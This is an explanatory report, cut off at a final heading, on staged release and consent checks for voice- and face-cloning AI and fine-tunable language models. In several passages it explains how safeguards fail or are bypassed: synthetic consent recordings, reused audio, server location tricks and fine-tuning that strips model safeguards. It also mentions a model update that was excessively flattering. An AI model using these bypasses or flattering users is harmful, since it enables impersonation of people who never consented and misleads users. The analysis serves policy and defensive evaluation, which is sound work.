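# Staged release and consent checks for AI capabilities that can be misused with little data

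## How a small sample becomes a copy, and where access can be restricted

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, by size, audience or function, with time between the steps to study misuse. Developers have used it for systems that a person can use to cause harm with very little material, such as a few seconds of somebody's speech, a few photographs of a face or a short written instruction. Many of these systems also have gates, which are conditions a user must meet before using a capability, such as payment, proof of identity or the developer's approval. A consent check is a gate that requires evidence that the person in the recording or photographs has agreed. Voice-cloning companies, makers of image generators and language-model laboratories have all put gates in different places, and much of the difference comes from how the copying works.

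### Two costs

Copying a person with AI takes two steps, and the first requires many orders of magnitude more resources than the second. First, somebody trains a general model, which takes a huge collection of other people's speech or pictures and a great deal of computing. Then somebody uses the model to copy a particular person, which takes little more than a reference sample (the recording or photographs from which the model makes its copy).

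The clearest numbers come from speech. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft model that turns text into speech in the voice of a short recording. Microsoft trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks from about 7,000 speakers, using 16 data-centre graphics processors for 800,000 training steps. The trained model can copy a new speaker from 3 seconds of audio, one 72-millionth of the speech used to train it. Qwen (2026), the model-building team at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained Qwen3-TTS on more than 5 million hours of speech, over eighty times as much as VALL-E, but it still needs a 3-second sample to copy a voice.

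An attacker who can use somebody else's model only has to direct it at a target. Data requirements used to protect people by accident. In 2018, a system that supported many voices usually needed tens of minutes of training data for each one, according to *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues). Actors and politicians have that much clean speech in public, but most people don't. Almost everyone, however, has left 3 seconds of speech somewhere, such as in a voicemail greeting or the background of a friend's video, and can't remove all of it. Once the model is available, having little data in public no longer protects a person. The model is the expensive part, so restricting access to it can be effective.

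Longer voice samples give better copies. Wang and colleagues tested VALL-E on 108 speakers, most of them British, and scored the likeness with an automatic speaker-recognition model. The score rose from 0.382 with a 3-second sample to 0.484 with 10 seconds, while real recordings of the same people scored between 0.546 and 0.620. Human listeners rated the copies 3.81 out of 5 for similarity and the real recordings 4.29. For audiobook readers, whose speech resembles the training data, the ratings were much closer (4.38 against 4.5). Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small range of accents in the training data. If they are right, any protection an unusual accent still gave a person in 2023 depended on gaps in the general training data, which developers fill when they train on more speech.

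### A recording turned into a vector

Several methods can turn a small sample into a copy, and they leave different data on disk. The system that Jia and colleagues built at Google uses a speaker encoder, a neural network that compresses a recording into a speaker embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers describing the voice.

Google trained the encoder for speaker verification, the automatic test of whether two recordings come from the same person, and not for imitation. It used the method in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The training data were 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people, labelled by speaker but without transcripts. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the embeddings of two recordings, each scaled to length 1, their cosine similarity is the dot product $e_1 \cdot e_2$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.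 Training raises this number for two recordings of one speaker and lowers it for recordings of different speakers, with most of the weight on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. The embedding therefore retains what stays constant about a voice as the words and the background noise change.

Copying then goes as follows:

1. The encoder cuts the sample into windows of 0.8 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and computes 256 numbers for each window. It averages them and rescales the result to length 1.
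2. A synthesizer network reads the new text as a string of phonemes (units of sound) and attaches the 256 numbers at every time step. It outputs a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each band of frequencies carries from moment to moment.
3. A vocoder network converts the spectrogram into a sound wave.

Copying a voice this way does not change any of the three networks or require a transcript of the sample. It adds only the vector of 256 numbers, which takes up about a kilobyte at ordinary precision. A service can store the vector under a name and delete the recording. Registering a voice so that a system can later recognise or reproduce it is called speaker enrollment. Recognition and reproduction can use the same vector, so a company that clones voices this way already has most of what it needs to check whose voice it is cloning.

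The 2018 copies were little more than recognisable. On the cleaner of two test sets, listeners rated copies of speakers from outside the training data 3.28 out of 5 for similarity to the real voice, while two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67. The copies reproduced pitch and the broad character of the voice but often missed finer habits of rhythm and intonation.

### A recording used as a prompt

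VALL-E has no separate description of the voice. It works like a language model that continues a text, except that the text is sound.

To make this possible, an audio codec (a compression program, in this case a neural network) converts speech into discrete codes. It produces 75 frames per second with eight codes per frame, each code drawn from a table of 1,024 entries. Three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes, a little over two kilobytes. The first code in each frame does most of the work of reconstruction, and the later ones add progressively finer detail. If $x$ is the string of phonemes, $\tilde{C}$ the codes of the sample and $C$ the codes of the speech to generate, with $c_j$ the sequence of $j$-th codes, the model computes

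$$p(C \mid x, \tilde{C}) = p(c_1 \mid \tilde{c}_1, x)\,\prod_{j=2}^{8} p(c_j \mid c_{<j}, x, \tilde{C}).$$

One network generates the first layer of codes frame by frame, which lets it determine the speed of the speech as it goes. Another network generates the remaining seven layers, each for all frames at once.

The user supplies the sample, a transcript of the sample and the new text. The software joins the transcript to the new text, uses the sample's codes as the beginning of the audio, and has the model continue from there. The most likely continuation of a recording is more of the same voice, so the model produces the new words in that voice. Wang and colleagues call this in-context learning, a term from text models, meaning that the model handles a case outside its training by using the information in its input, with no change to its weights. In one of their experiments, removing the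 sample from the input of the network that generates the leading codes lowered the similarity score from 0.585 to 0.236 but left the rate of wrong words at 5.9%. The model also copies other features of the sample, such as the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room, even if the user didn't request them.

That network learned to clone voices through ordinary training on long recordings, in which each stretch of audio serves as a prompt for the next, rather than through separate training on cloning. This makes the ability hard to leave out, since a model that continues speech well will tend to continue it in the same voice.

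OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company opened only to a small group of partners in 2024, also takes the speaker's voice from the input but generates sound differently. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model needs a 15-second sample and the matching text. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, a process known as diffusion, until the result resembles how that speaker would say the new words. OpenAI does not train the model for each voice. The programmer Simon Willison, who had assumed that it did, compares the method to prompt engineering, which means steering a text model through its input (Willison, 2024, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*). OpenAI also built each of the six preset voices in its public, commercial text-to-speech service from a 15-second recording by a professional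 actor.

Recent open models use the prompt alone or offer a choice between a prompt and a speaker embedding. Qwen3-TTS accepts either a recording, from which it computes a speaker embedding, or a recording with its transcript, which it treats as a prompt. The embedding allows cloning in real time, and the prompt better preserves the rhythm and melody of the speech. Drama 3, a 35-billion-parameter speech model from Fish Audio (2026), has no audio encoder. It takes reference recordings only as codes in the prompt, at about 21.5 positions per second, so a 15-second sample takes up about 320 positions in an input that can run to thousands.

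Copying a voice from a prompt requires no voice profile and no training run that somebody might notice, and nothing about the speaker has to be kept after the request. If a cloning service makes its customers enroll a voice first, that is the service's own requirement, and somebody who runs the same kind of model at home can skip it.

### A few photographs and a short training run

For images, the classic method changes the model itself through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a text-to-image model for a few minutes on 3 to 5 photographs of one subject.

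DreamBooth starts with a diffusion model, which has been trained to recover a clean picture from a noisy version and a caption. It pairs every photograph of the subject with a caption of the form "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters with almost no prior meaning in the model. Fine-tuning on these pairs makes the model associate the string with the subject. Afterwards, the prompt "a [V] dog on the beach" produces a picture of that particular dog on a beach.

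Done naively, this damages the model. The word "dog" drifts towards the one dog in the photographs, and the poses start to repeat. DreamBooth therefore has the original model generate around 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs before the fine-tuning begins, and mixes them into the training. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,w_t\,\big\|\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\;c)-x\big\|^2\;+\;\lambda\,w_{t'}\,\big\|\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'}x_{pr}+\sigma_{t'}\epsilon',\;c_{pr})-x_{pr}\big\|^2\Big].$$

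Here $x$ is a photograph of the subject and $c$ is the encoded caption containing [V]. $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are random noise, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the mixture of picture and noise at noise levels $t$ and $t'$, and $w$ weights those levels. The function $\hat{x}_\theta$ gives the model's estimate of the clean picture. In the second half of the formula, $x_{pr}$ is one of the pre-generated dog pictures and $c_{pr}$ encodes the plain caption "a dog". The first half penalises the model for failing to reconstruct this particular dog when the caption contains [V], and the second penalises it for losing its general ability to draw dogs. The factor $\lambda$ balances the two, and Ruiz and colleagues set it to 1. About 1,000 training steps are enough, which takes 5 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

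The penalty for forgetting slightly reduces resemblance to the real subject, from a score of 0.712 to 0.684, and adds some variety of pose. A person who only wants to use the model to make pictures of one victim could probably drop the penalty.

In two side experiments, Ruiz and colleagues varied the caption and the number of photographs. When they kept the same photographs but left the class word, such as "dog" or "backpack", out of the caption, the likeness score fell from 0.744 to 0.303. Most of the copy therefore comes from what the general model already contains about things of that type. The user also needs fewer photographs when the type of subject is more common. For a corgi, one photograph gave a score of 0.798 and four gave 0.876, while for an unusual backpack the scores were 0.494 and 0.604.

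All 30 of their test subjects were objects or pets. Human faces are presumably closer to the corgi than to the backpack, but they didn't test that. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied model variants that imitate identifiable people and reported that making one can take as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of video memory and about 15 minutes. Twenty images is more than five, but still well within what an ordinary social-media account holds.

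DreamBooth in its original form leaves behind a complete altered model, as large as the one it started from. The variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted are mostly much smaller, thanks to a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. A neural network consists largely of big matrices of numbers. Low-rank adaptation freezes each original matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learns only a correction:

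$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and $r$ is tiny. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows and $r = 4$, this means training about 98,000 numbers and leaving 151 million alone. With GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, Hu and colleagues reduced what they had to save for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The saved pair of matrices is an adapter. An adapter for a face is a small file that does nothing by itself but makes the common base model produce images of that person. The file is easy to share, and whoever receives it needs neither the photographs nor the 15 minutes. With a voice prompt, by contrast, every new user has to find a sample. Later image methods have become more like the voice model. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reviews one of them, FastComposer, which uses an image encoder to represent the subject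 and needs no fine-tuning.

### When there is nobody to ask

Language models, too, are expensive to build but cheap to adapt to a harmful purpose. Fine-tuning does this with little data. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat models learning harmful behaviour from a handful of examples as a threat that developers should train their models to resist. They add that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe beforehand, and that users have already tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to switch off their safeguards. Often a user doesn't need to fine-tune the model at all. If it can find flaws in software, a paragraph of instructions may be enough to direct it at someone else's software.

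A consent check is possible for a cloned voice or face because it belongs to an identifiable person, who can agree or refuse and record the answer. A request for code that breaks into a server does not involve copying anyone, so there is no such person to ask. The eventual victims are whoever runs the vulnerable software, and the developer and the user may not know who they are.

Inspecting the request does not reliably show whether its purpose is harmful either, because a security engineer testing her own network and an intruder probing it may type the same words. Casper and colleagues give offensive and defensive hacking as their example of capabilities too closely entangled to separate easily. The engineer and the intruder differ in who they are and what they mean to do with the answer. The remaining way to restrict such uses is vetted access, which limits hosted use to customers whose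 identity and purpose the developer has checked.

Developers can also try to remove hazardous subjects from the training data, so that a few examples are no longer enough to bring the ability out. Casper and colleagues review such attempts, and the results are mixed. Filters that removed whole scientific domains considerably reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons topics, but one filter that OpenAI applied to its open model gpt-oss had little effect, and filtering has not worked durably against simple tendencies such as toxic language. It is hard to see an equivalent for voices, because a speech model must learn how voices differ both to imitate them and to do most of its legitimate work.

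### From closed to open

All of this assumes that the attacker has access to the model, and that access can be more or less restricted. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests and receive results, and the developer can monitor this traffic and stop it.

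*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range of release options into six levels. Solaiman treats the choice of who gets access as separate from the technical form of release. A developer can offer either a hosted model or a downloadable one to the public or to twenty laboratories.

| Form of release | What the user gets | Where a gate can attach | What the developer can still withdraw |
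|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or samples the developer chose | Inside the organisation | Everything |
| Staged | A smaller model or a narrower function, or early entry for a few | Each step | The steps still to come |
| Hosted interface | A web page or chat window | Account, enrollment, generation | Accounts, functions, the model |
| Programming interface (API) | Access for the user's own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Account, enrollment, generation | Accounts, functions, the model |
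| Downloadable | The weights | The download | Future downloads |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Nowhere, apart from licence terms | Almost nothing |

Staged release differs from the other five items in this list because it describes how access changes over time rather than a fixed level of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, and by the end anyone could download the full model.

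The gates themselves attach at four points, and each can see something different.

A service can restrict access at the account level, where it identifies the user. It can require an identity document, an institutional address or a payment, put people on a waiting list, or cap the number of requests. Solaiman notes that mandatory accounts also help a developer trace patterns of misuse to a particular user. These controls work the same way for voices, faces and text.

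Enrollment is the natural place for a consent check because the service has received the reference sample, such as the victim's recording or photographs, but has not yet generated anything from it. A hosted fine-tuning service receives its training examples at the same point, so the developer can inspect those too, but a plain text request has no equivalent step.

During generation, the service has access to the user's request, which gives the words to be spoken or the scene to be drawn, and then to the output. It can filter either one, return a fixed answer to a dangerous request, or hide a watermark in the output. Developers decide which content a filter treats as dangerous. The filter released with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, mainly caught sexual content and let violence and gore through.

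The last point at which a developer can restrict access is the model's weights. The developer can keep them private, encrypt them, give them only to approved applicants, or publish them under a licence that forbids certain uses.

### What a developer can take back

With hosted access, every generation passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can apply its access checks each time. It can also revoke an account's access later, or replace a faulty filter overnight for all users. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outsiders found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a release that OpenAI cannot reverse and that was drawing over 3 million downloads a month at the time of their paper.

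A gated download checks the applicant only once. After that, the file is on the applicant's computer, and the developer can't see what happens to it. The applicant can forward the file or share the login, so Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism, though she still considers them a worthwhile barrier. Filters shipped with the weights are separate programs that the user can delete. Licence terms remain in force, but to enforce them the owner must discover the violation, which usually happens out of sight, and pay for a lawsuit. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), safety training is the only protection that still applies after release, and its value depends on whether it survives further training by others. Under the framework, a developer that concludes after release that a model was too dangerous to publish can rely only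 on countermeasures elsewhere in society.

Hosted and downloadable models do differ in how far access can be restricted, but the difference is sometimes overstated. Closing a hosted account does not remove the fake recordings its owner has already made. And when the main sites stop carrying a downloadable model, Casper and colleagues expect it to become much less accessible, even though existing copies keep working. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes publishing a model from giving people access to it, because access also depends on computing resources and on how easy to use and useful the model is. Hardware requirements alone still keep most people from using the very largest language models, but they are hardly a barrier to copying a person. The larger version of Qwen3-TTS, for example, has 1.7 billion parameters, or about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes each.

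A developer could try to prevent cloning by publishing only a model that speaks in preset voices. Qwen's "CustomVoice" models are limited in this way, though Qwen also released its "Base" models, which can clone. The limit works on a server because users can only choose from the voices offered, and OpenAI relies on this with its six preset voices. It would probably fail if users could download the weights. Qwen makes its preset voices by lightly fine-tuning the base model on particular speakers, and anyone with the weights and somewhat more than 3 seconds of a victim's speech could try fine-tuning the model on that speech.

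## Consent recordings and speaker checks in voice cloning

A voice-cloning service that checks consent usually asks for a reference sample and a consent recording, in which the speaker reads a sentence the service has chosen. Software then checks whether the speaker read the right words and whether the voice is the same in both recordings. Some services have skipped these checks and just asked the customer to tick a box.

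### The steps of the check

The text-to-speech company Speechify sets out the whole procedure in a guide for software developers, Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*:

1. The customer sends Speechify the speaker's full name and receives a phrase. The phrase works once, for that customer only, and soon expires.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud. The customer's software records this and sends the recording to Speechify along with the reference sample.
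3. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and Speechify compares the transcript with the phrase it issued.
4. Speechify compares the voice in the consent recording with the voice in the sample. If both comparisons succeed, it creates the cloned voice and keeps the recording as evidence.

The service refuses if the words are wrong, if the voices differ, or if the recording is too quiet, short or damaged to judge.

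Both comparisons are needed. Someone who has downloaded an interview with the victim does not have a recording of the victim reading the required sentence, so the word check stops them from submitting the interview as consent. If they read the sentence themselves and submit the interview as the voice sample, the voice comparison is meant to detect that the speakers are different.

Services differ in how they choose the consent phrase. OpenAI publishes one fixed phrase in each of sixteen languages and rejects any recording that departs from it. In the English version, the speaker claims to own the voice and says, "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model." A fixed phrase is easy to check, but a recording of it stays valid until the wording changes, while a fresh phrase makes all earlier recordings useless.

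*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, describes a design that uses new phrases for each speaker and doesn't compare voices. In the demonstration, a language model writes about 20 words for the speaker to read, including a statement of consent that names the cloning model and an everyday remark that adds a variety of sounds. Hugging Face recommends recording directly from a microphone and not accepting uploaded files. Once the transcript matches the phrase, the software clones the voice from the consent recording itself, so there is no separate sample to compare it with.

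### Scores, thresholds and errors

When there are two recordings, speaker verification computes a similarity score $s$, typically the cosine similarity of their speaker embeddings. The service accepts the pair if $s \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold the vendor chooses. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, describes a comparison of this type in *Custom Voices*, its announcement of a voice cloning feature. Most other vendors say only that the voices must match.

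Two recordings of one person never score exactly 1, because people catch colds and change microphones. Two strangers sometimes sound alike. The scores of matching and non-matching pairs therefore overlap, and every threshold produces some errors of two kinds:

- False acceptance: the service accepts recordings of two different people. Its rate is $P(s \geq \tau \mid \text{different speakers})$.
- False rejection: the service refuses two recordings of the same person. Its rate is $P(s < \tau \mid \text{same speaker})$.

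Raising the speaker check's similarity threshold lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate. A vendor can lower both rates at once only with a better encoder or better recordings.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 applications, and in 1% of them the applicant fraudulently attaches someone else's speech and reads the phrase in his own voice. Suppose also that the speaker check has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 5%.

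| | Honest applications | Fraudulent applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,405 | 1 | 9,406 |
| Refused | 495 | 99 | 594 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The check stops 99 of the 100 frauds, but five out of six people it refuses are honest. They are also the ones who will complain, so a vendor that watches its support queue has a strong reason to lower the threshold or let people try again.

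The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs allows five attempts for its more accurate product and then sends the customer to a manual check. If the attempts in the example were independent, allowing five would reduce the number of honest people refused from 495 to almost none and raise the number of frauds passed from 1 to about 5 ($100 \times (1 - 0.99^5) \approx 4.9$). Both changes would be smaller in practice because real attempts are not independent. A person with a bad microphone tends to fail every time, and so does a fraudster who sounds nothing like his victim.

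The percentages here are illustrative. OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Speechify give no error rates in their voice-cloning instructions, so outsiders can't tell how strict any of these checks is.

### When the consent recording is synthetic

The 1% false acceptance rate was for a fraudster speaking in his own voice. If he has access to another cloning tool, he may be able to submit a synthetic recording that contains the right words. The speaker comparison then tests for the likeness that cloning systems are built to produce.

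Let $q$ be the share of fraudulent applicants who submit synthetic speech and $p$ the share of those recordings that pass. The number of frauds accepted becomes

$$100 \times \big[(1-q)\times 0.01 + q\,p\big].$$

If half of the fraudsters use synthetic speech and 80% of their recordings pass, the service accepts about 40 frauds instead of 1. If all the fraudsters use it, the service accepts 80. The check still refuses 495 honest people in either case, but most of its benefit disappears.

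The value of $p$ in practice is unclear. Tests of VALL-E give a rough idea, since its copies from 10-second samples scored not far below real recordings of the same people. A threshold that refuses only 5% of honest speakers must be somewhat below the average score for real recordings, so it is probably close to the average for the copies. These averages are for one model and one encoder, so they don't give a value for $p$. But a vendor that raised the threshold to keep copies out would refuse many more honest customers, and would have to keep raising it as cloning improved.

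Hugging Face concedes that somebody could produce the consent phrase with another speech system, and suggests that later versions might check where the audio came from or use data from the moment of recording. A separate detector of synthetic speech would help if it were reliable, but NBC Miami reports that detection software often struggles to tell real voices from synthetic ones. A short time limit gives a fraudster less time to prepare, though current models need only seconds. For now, the effectiveness of each vendor's check depends partly on the least careful cloning tool available, and some users simply switch to a service with no check.

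### One voice, but not necessarily a willing speaker

Even when nobody uses synthetic speech to cheat, passing the check shows only that the same voice is in both recordings, not that the speaker knew what the recording was for or agreed freely.

xAI claims more than this. Its customers read a passphrase aloud while software transcribes it in real time, which the company describes as verifying their "consent and presence". The example on its page is "My voice is my key", which contains no agreement to anything. A person could read that sentence for a stranger without any idea that a cloning service was involved. One commenter under Hugging Face's post reported suspicious requests, from people he hardly knew, for seemingly random recordings of his voice. Phrases that mention voice cloning are better protection against this sort of trick, because reading them out tells the speaker what is about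 to happen. No phrase protects somebody who is reading under pressure.

The wording also determines what the speaker has agreed to. Microsoft requires speakers to give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, and to state that they know of the plan to make a synthetic version. The customer types in both names, which must match the spoken ones. This ties the consent to one company, although a match between a spoken name and a typed name does not prove identity. OpenAI's phrase names only OpenAI, so an actor who reads it has not said which of OpenAI's customers may use the voice. Neither phrase limits what the voice may later be used to say, so the actor and the customer have to settle that in a contract.

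### From tick boxes to recordings

ElevenLabs started with very few consent or speaker checks. In early 2023, its Voice Lab let users clone a voice from a one-minute clip and have it read up to 2,500 characters of text. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reports that people made cloned celebrity voices read offensive material, and that the company then promised more safeguards. According to TweakTown, these included user verification and a way to check whether a recording was AI-generated, both of which it would have expected at launch. These measures help to identify the culprit or expose the fake afterwards, but neither requires consent from the person whose voice is cloned.

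In January 2024, before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to clone Joe Biden's voice for automated phone calls that discouraged people from voting. The consultant was fined $6 million.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, then examined how easily anyone could do the same to a private person. It published the results in March 2025 in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. Justin Brookman, the organisation's director of technology policy, explained the design in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025). The researchers chose six companies with varying safeguards that offered cloning free or cheaply. They tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio.

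Attempts to clone a voice succeeded easily on four of the six services. These four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, relied on self-attestation, in which the customer ticks a box or makes a similar declaration of having the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required speech recorded for the purpose. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name, an email address or both to sign up, and they charged nothing for a clone. ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI $1.

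Descript required users to record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami calls this somewhat effective, since falsifying the statement would be difficult without another cloning service, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports Consumer Reports' view that a user could easily bypass it. Resemble AI required live audio for a user's first clone, but the researchers got past that restriction with existing audio. Because Resemble AI had a safeguard that failed, NBC Miami includes it among five products with easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports leaves it out of the four it counts as lacking basic ones.

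The study shows what was possible with six products in early 2025. It was not meant to measure error rates, and it included no honest applicants, so it cannot show how often the stricter services wrongly refuse people. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the researchers also reviewed privacy policies and questioned the companies, not all of which replied. These limits hardly affect the main finding, because anyone willing to lie can get past a tick box.

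Consumer Reports recommended that companies require speakers to record a unique script. It also recommended that they collect credit card details, so that fraudulent audio can be traced to a customer, and block phrases common in scams.

Resemble AI said it had "implemented robust safeguards". Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs listed several: customer screening, signed data in each file to show its origin, a spoken test called voice CAPTCHA, and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. The ElevenLabs reply is accurate but incomplete, because the researchers had still cloned an employee's voice by ticking a box. The block did not cover the employee, who was not a public figure, and ElevenLabs reserved the spoken test for its high-fidelity product.

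Speechify did not answer the researchers' questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles prepared the complaint for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. It argues a case against the company, but it rests on tests that others could repeat. By then Speechify Studio, the company's voice-over product, displayed a script for the speaker to read, but the testers found that it accepted recordings with entirely different words. They also cloned Biden's voice and used the clone to repeat the message from the New Hampshire calls. An unchecked script is arguably worse than a tick box, because it looks like a safeguard to anyone who doesn't test it.

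The draft is dated 27 July 2026. On 23 September Speechify ended self-attestation in its programming interface, where customers had submitted only the speaker's name and email address, and made the single-use phrase procedure compulsory. It gave customers less than its usual twelve months' notice and called cloning without checking the speaker's consent "a safety liability". Voices already cloned under the old rule kept working. Speechify's *Voice Cloning* applies the new rule to the company's web console too, where the speaker must read the phrase into a microphone even if the customer uploads the sample. Neither document mentions Speechify Studio.

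In June 2026, ElevenLabs added another safeguard that applies after a voice has been cloned. It began embedding SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, in its audio (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*). The watermark can help a listener with the right software recognise a fake, but someone who receives a fake phone call is unlikely to have that software.

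### What vendors require now

OpenAI has the most restrictive rules of the large vendors. Only eligible customers can clone a voice from a recording, and they have to go through its sales team. The speaker in the sample must match the speaker in the consent recording, and each organisation can create at most 20 such voices. In the 2024 preview of Voice Engine, partners had to promise OpenAI that they had the original speaker's explicit approval. The consent recording now provides some evidence of that approval. OpenAI also lets any API customer create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch. This needs no consent recording because it doesn't use a sample of anyone's voice. A customer could still describe a known person's voice, but OpenAI forbids such requests.

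Microsoft's customers can record the consent statement in its web portal or upload an existing file. OpenAI also takes the recording as an upload. Both companies therefore rely on the customer to have recorded a real person. This is more reasonable for OpenAI, which selects its customers, than it would be for a service open to everyone. Any vendor that offers cloning through a programming interface has a similar problem, because the customer's software makes the recording and the vendor receives a file. Speechify's fresh phrase at least shows that the file is recent.

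xAI has two routes with different requirements. In its web console, the user reads the passphrase and records about a minute of speech, and xAI compares the two. The company states that every custom voice goes through this process and that nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording. Its developer documentation, also titled xAI's *Custom Voices*, describes a second route for customers with an Enterprise contract. They send an audio file of up to two minutes, and this file is the only thing the interface requires. The list of fields has no place for a passphrase recording. xAI may obtain consent through the contract or check these customers in some other way, but the documented request doesn't fit the company's claim about every voice.

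Google offers voice cloning in its Gemini API as "voice replication". According to Google's *Voice replication*, a customer can use either a persistent voice ID or a "stateless" key, and Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* lists both as voices for the Gemini 3.8 speech models. The name "stateless" suggests that the key carries the voice data. If so, Google has no stored voice to delete when a speaker withdraws consent and would have to refuse the key instead.

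ElevenLabs offers instant cloning, which works from a short sample, and professional cloning, which trains on more speech and gives a closer copy. For a professional clone, the customer must read a displayed text aloud within 10 seconds, and ElevenLabs compares that voice with the uploaded speech before training starts. The company says this check is stricter because the resulting clone is better. But the stricter check applies to the product that is less attractive for fraud, since a scammer imitating a frightened grandson on a bad line needs a quick copy from a short clip more than a perfect one.

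ElevenLabs also has a list of "no-go voices", which it describes as a tool to detect and prevent the use of voices it considers especially high-risk. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, classes the block on celebrity voices as a hard technical restriction that applies whatever the user intends. ElevenLabs doesn't explain the method, but it presumably uses speaker verification in reverse, refusing a sample that matches a listed voice. Every upload then has to be compared with hundreds of voices. With 300 blocked voices and a false match rate of 0.1% for each, the service would wrongly block about 26% of ordinary users ($1 - 0.999^{300}$), assuming independent errors. To avoid this, the vendor would need a far stricter definition of a match, which would let through some imitations of people on the list. The list also doesn't protect people who are not famous.

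| Service | Evidence of consent | Who can create a clone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed phrase, matching speaker | Eligible customers, 20 voices each |
| Microsoft | Statement with speaker's and company's names, matching speaker | Customers of its speech service |
| xAI, console | Passphrase, matching speaker | Users in the United States outside Illinois, 30 voices per team |
| xAI, programming interface | No field for a consent recording | Enterprise customers |
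| Speechify, programming interface | Single-use phrase, matching speaker | Paying customers outside certain jurisdictions |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Displayed text read within 10 seconds, matching speaker | Users who pass within five attempts or a manual check |
| ElevenLabs, tested by Brookman's organisation in 2025 | Tick box | Anyone who paid $5 |
| Descript, tested in 2025 | Recorded consent statement | Anyone with a name and email address |
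| Resemble AI, tested in 2025 | Live recording | Anyone who paid $1 |

### Why Illinois is different

xAI launched its cloning feature on 30 April 2026 throughout the United States except Illinois. The exclusion was still in place on 28 June, according to a copy of the documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), and it remains in the current version. xAI gives no reason there. Enterprise DNA, a site that covered the launch, attributes it to the state's biometric privacy rules, and this is very likely right.

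The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints and face scans. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *The voiceprint you didn't mean to create* that a company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects such data, and must publish a policy for destroying it. A negligent violation costs $1,000 in statutory damages. A spoken passphrase is not a written release, so even a perfect consent recording would not satisfy the law on its own.

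The consent check may itself create a legal problem. xAI compares two recordings by computing a speaker embedding from each, and an embedding that can identify a person closely resembles a voiceprint. Epstein Becker Green's *AI meeting assistants and biometric privacy* describes a lawsuit in which an Illinois resident alleges that the speaker-recognition function in Fireflies.AI's meeting transcription software creates and keeps voiceprints without the consent the law requires. Dropping the check might not protect a cloning company, because many cloning systems compute a similar vector to copy the voice.

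ElevenLabs now faces such a claim in Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed on 11 May. The plaintiffs, who include an audiobook narrator, argue that a stolen voiceprint can't be replaced the way a password can. The suit came eleven days after xAI's launch, so it can't have caused the exclusion, but it shows the kind of risk xAI avoided.

Speechify also refuses to clone voices in some unnamed places and says that the list follows its legal obligations. It determines location from the IP address of the machine that sends the request, which for a business customer is the customer's server. A customer whose server is elsewhere can therefore still clone the voice of someone in an excluded place, with or without that person's knowledge, if the recordings pass the check.

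## Real people's faces in image and video generators

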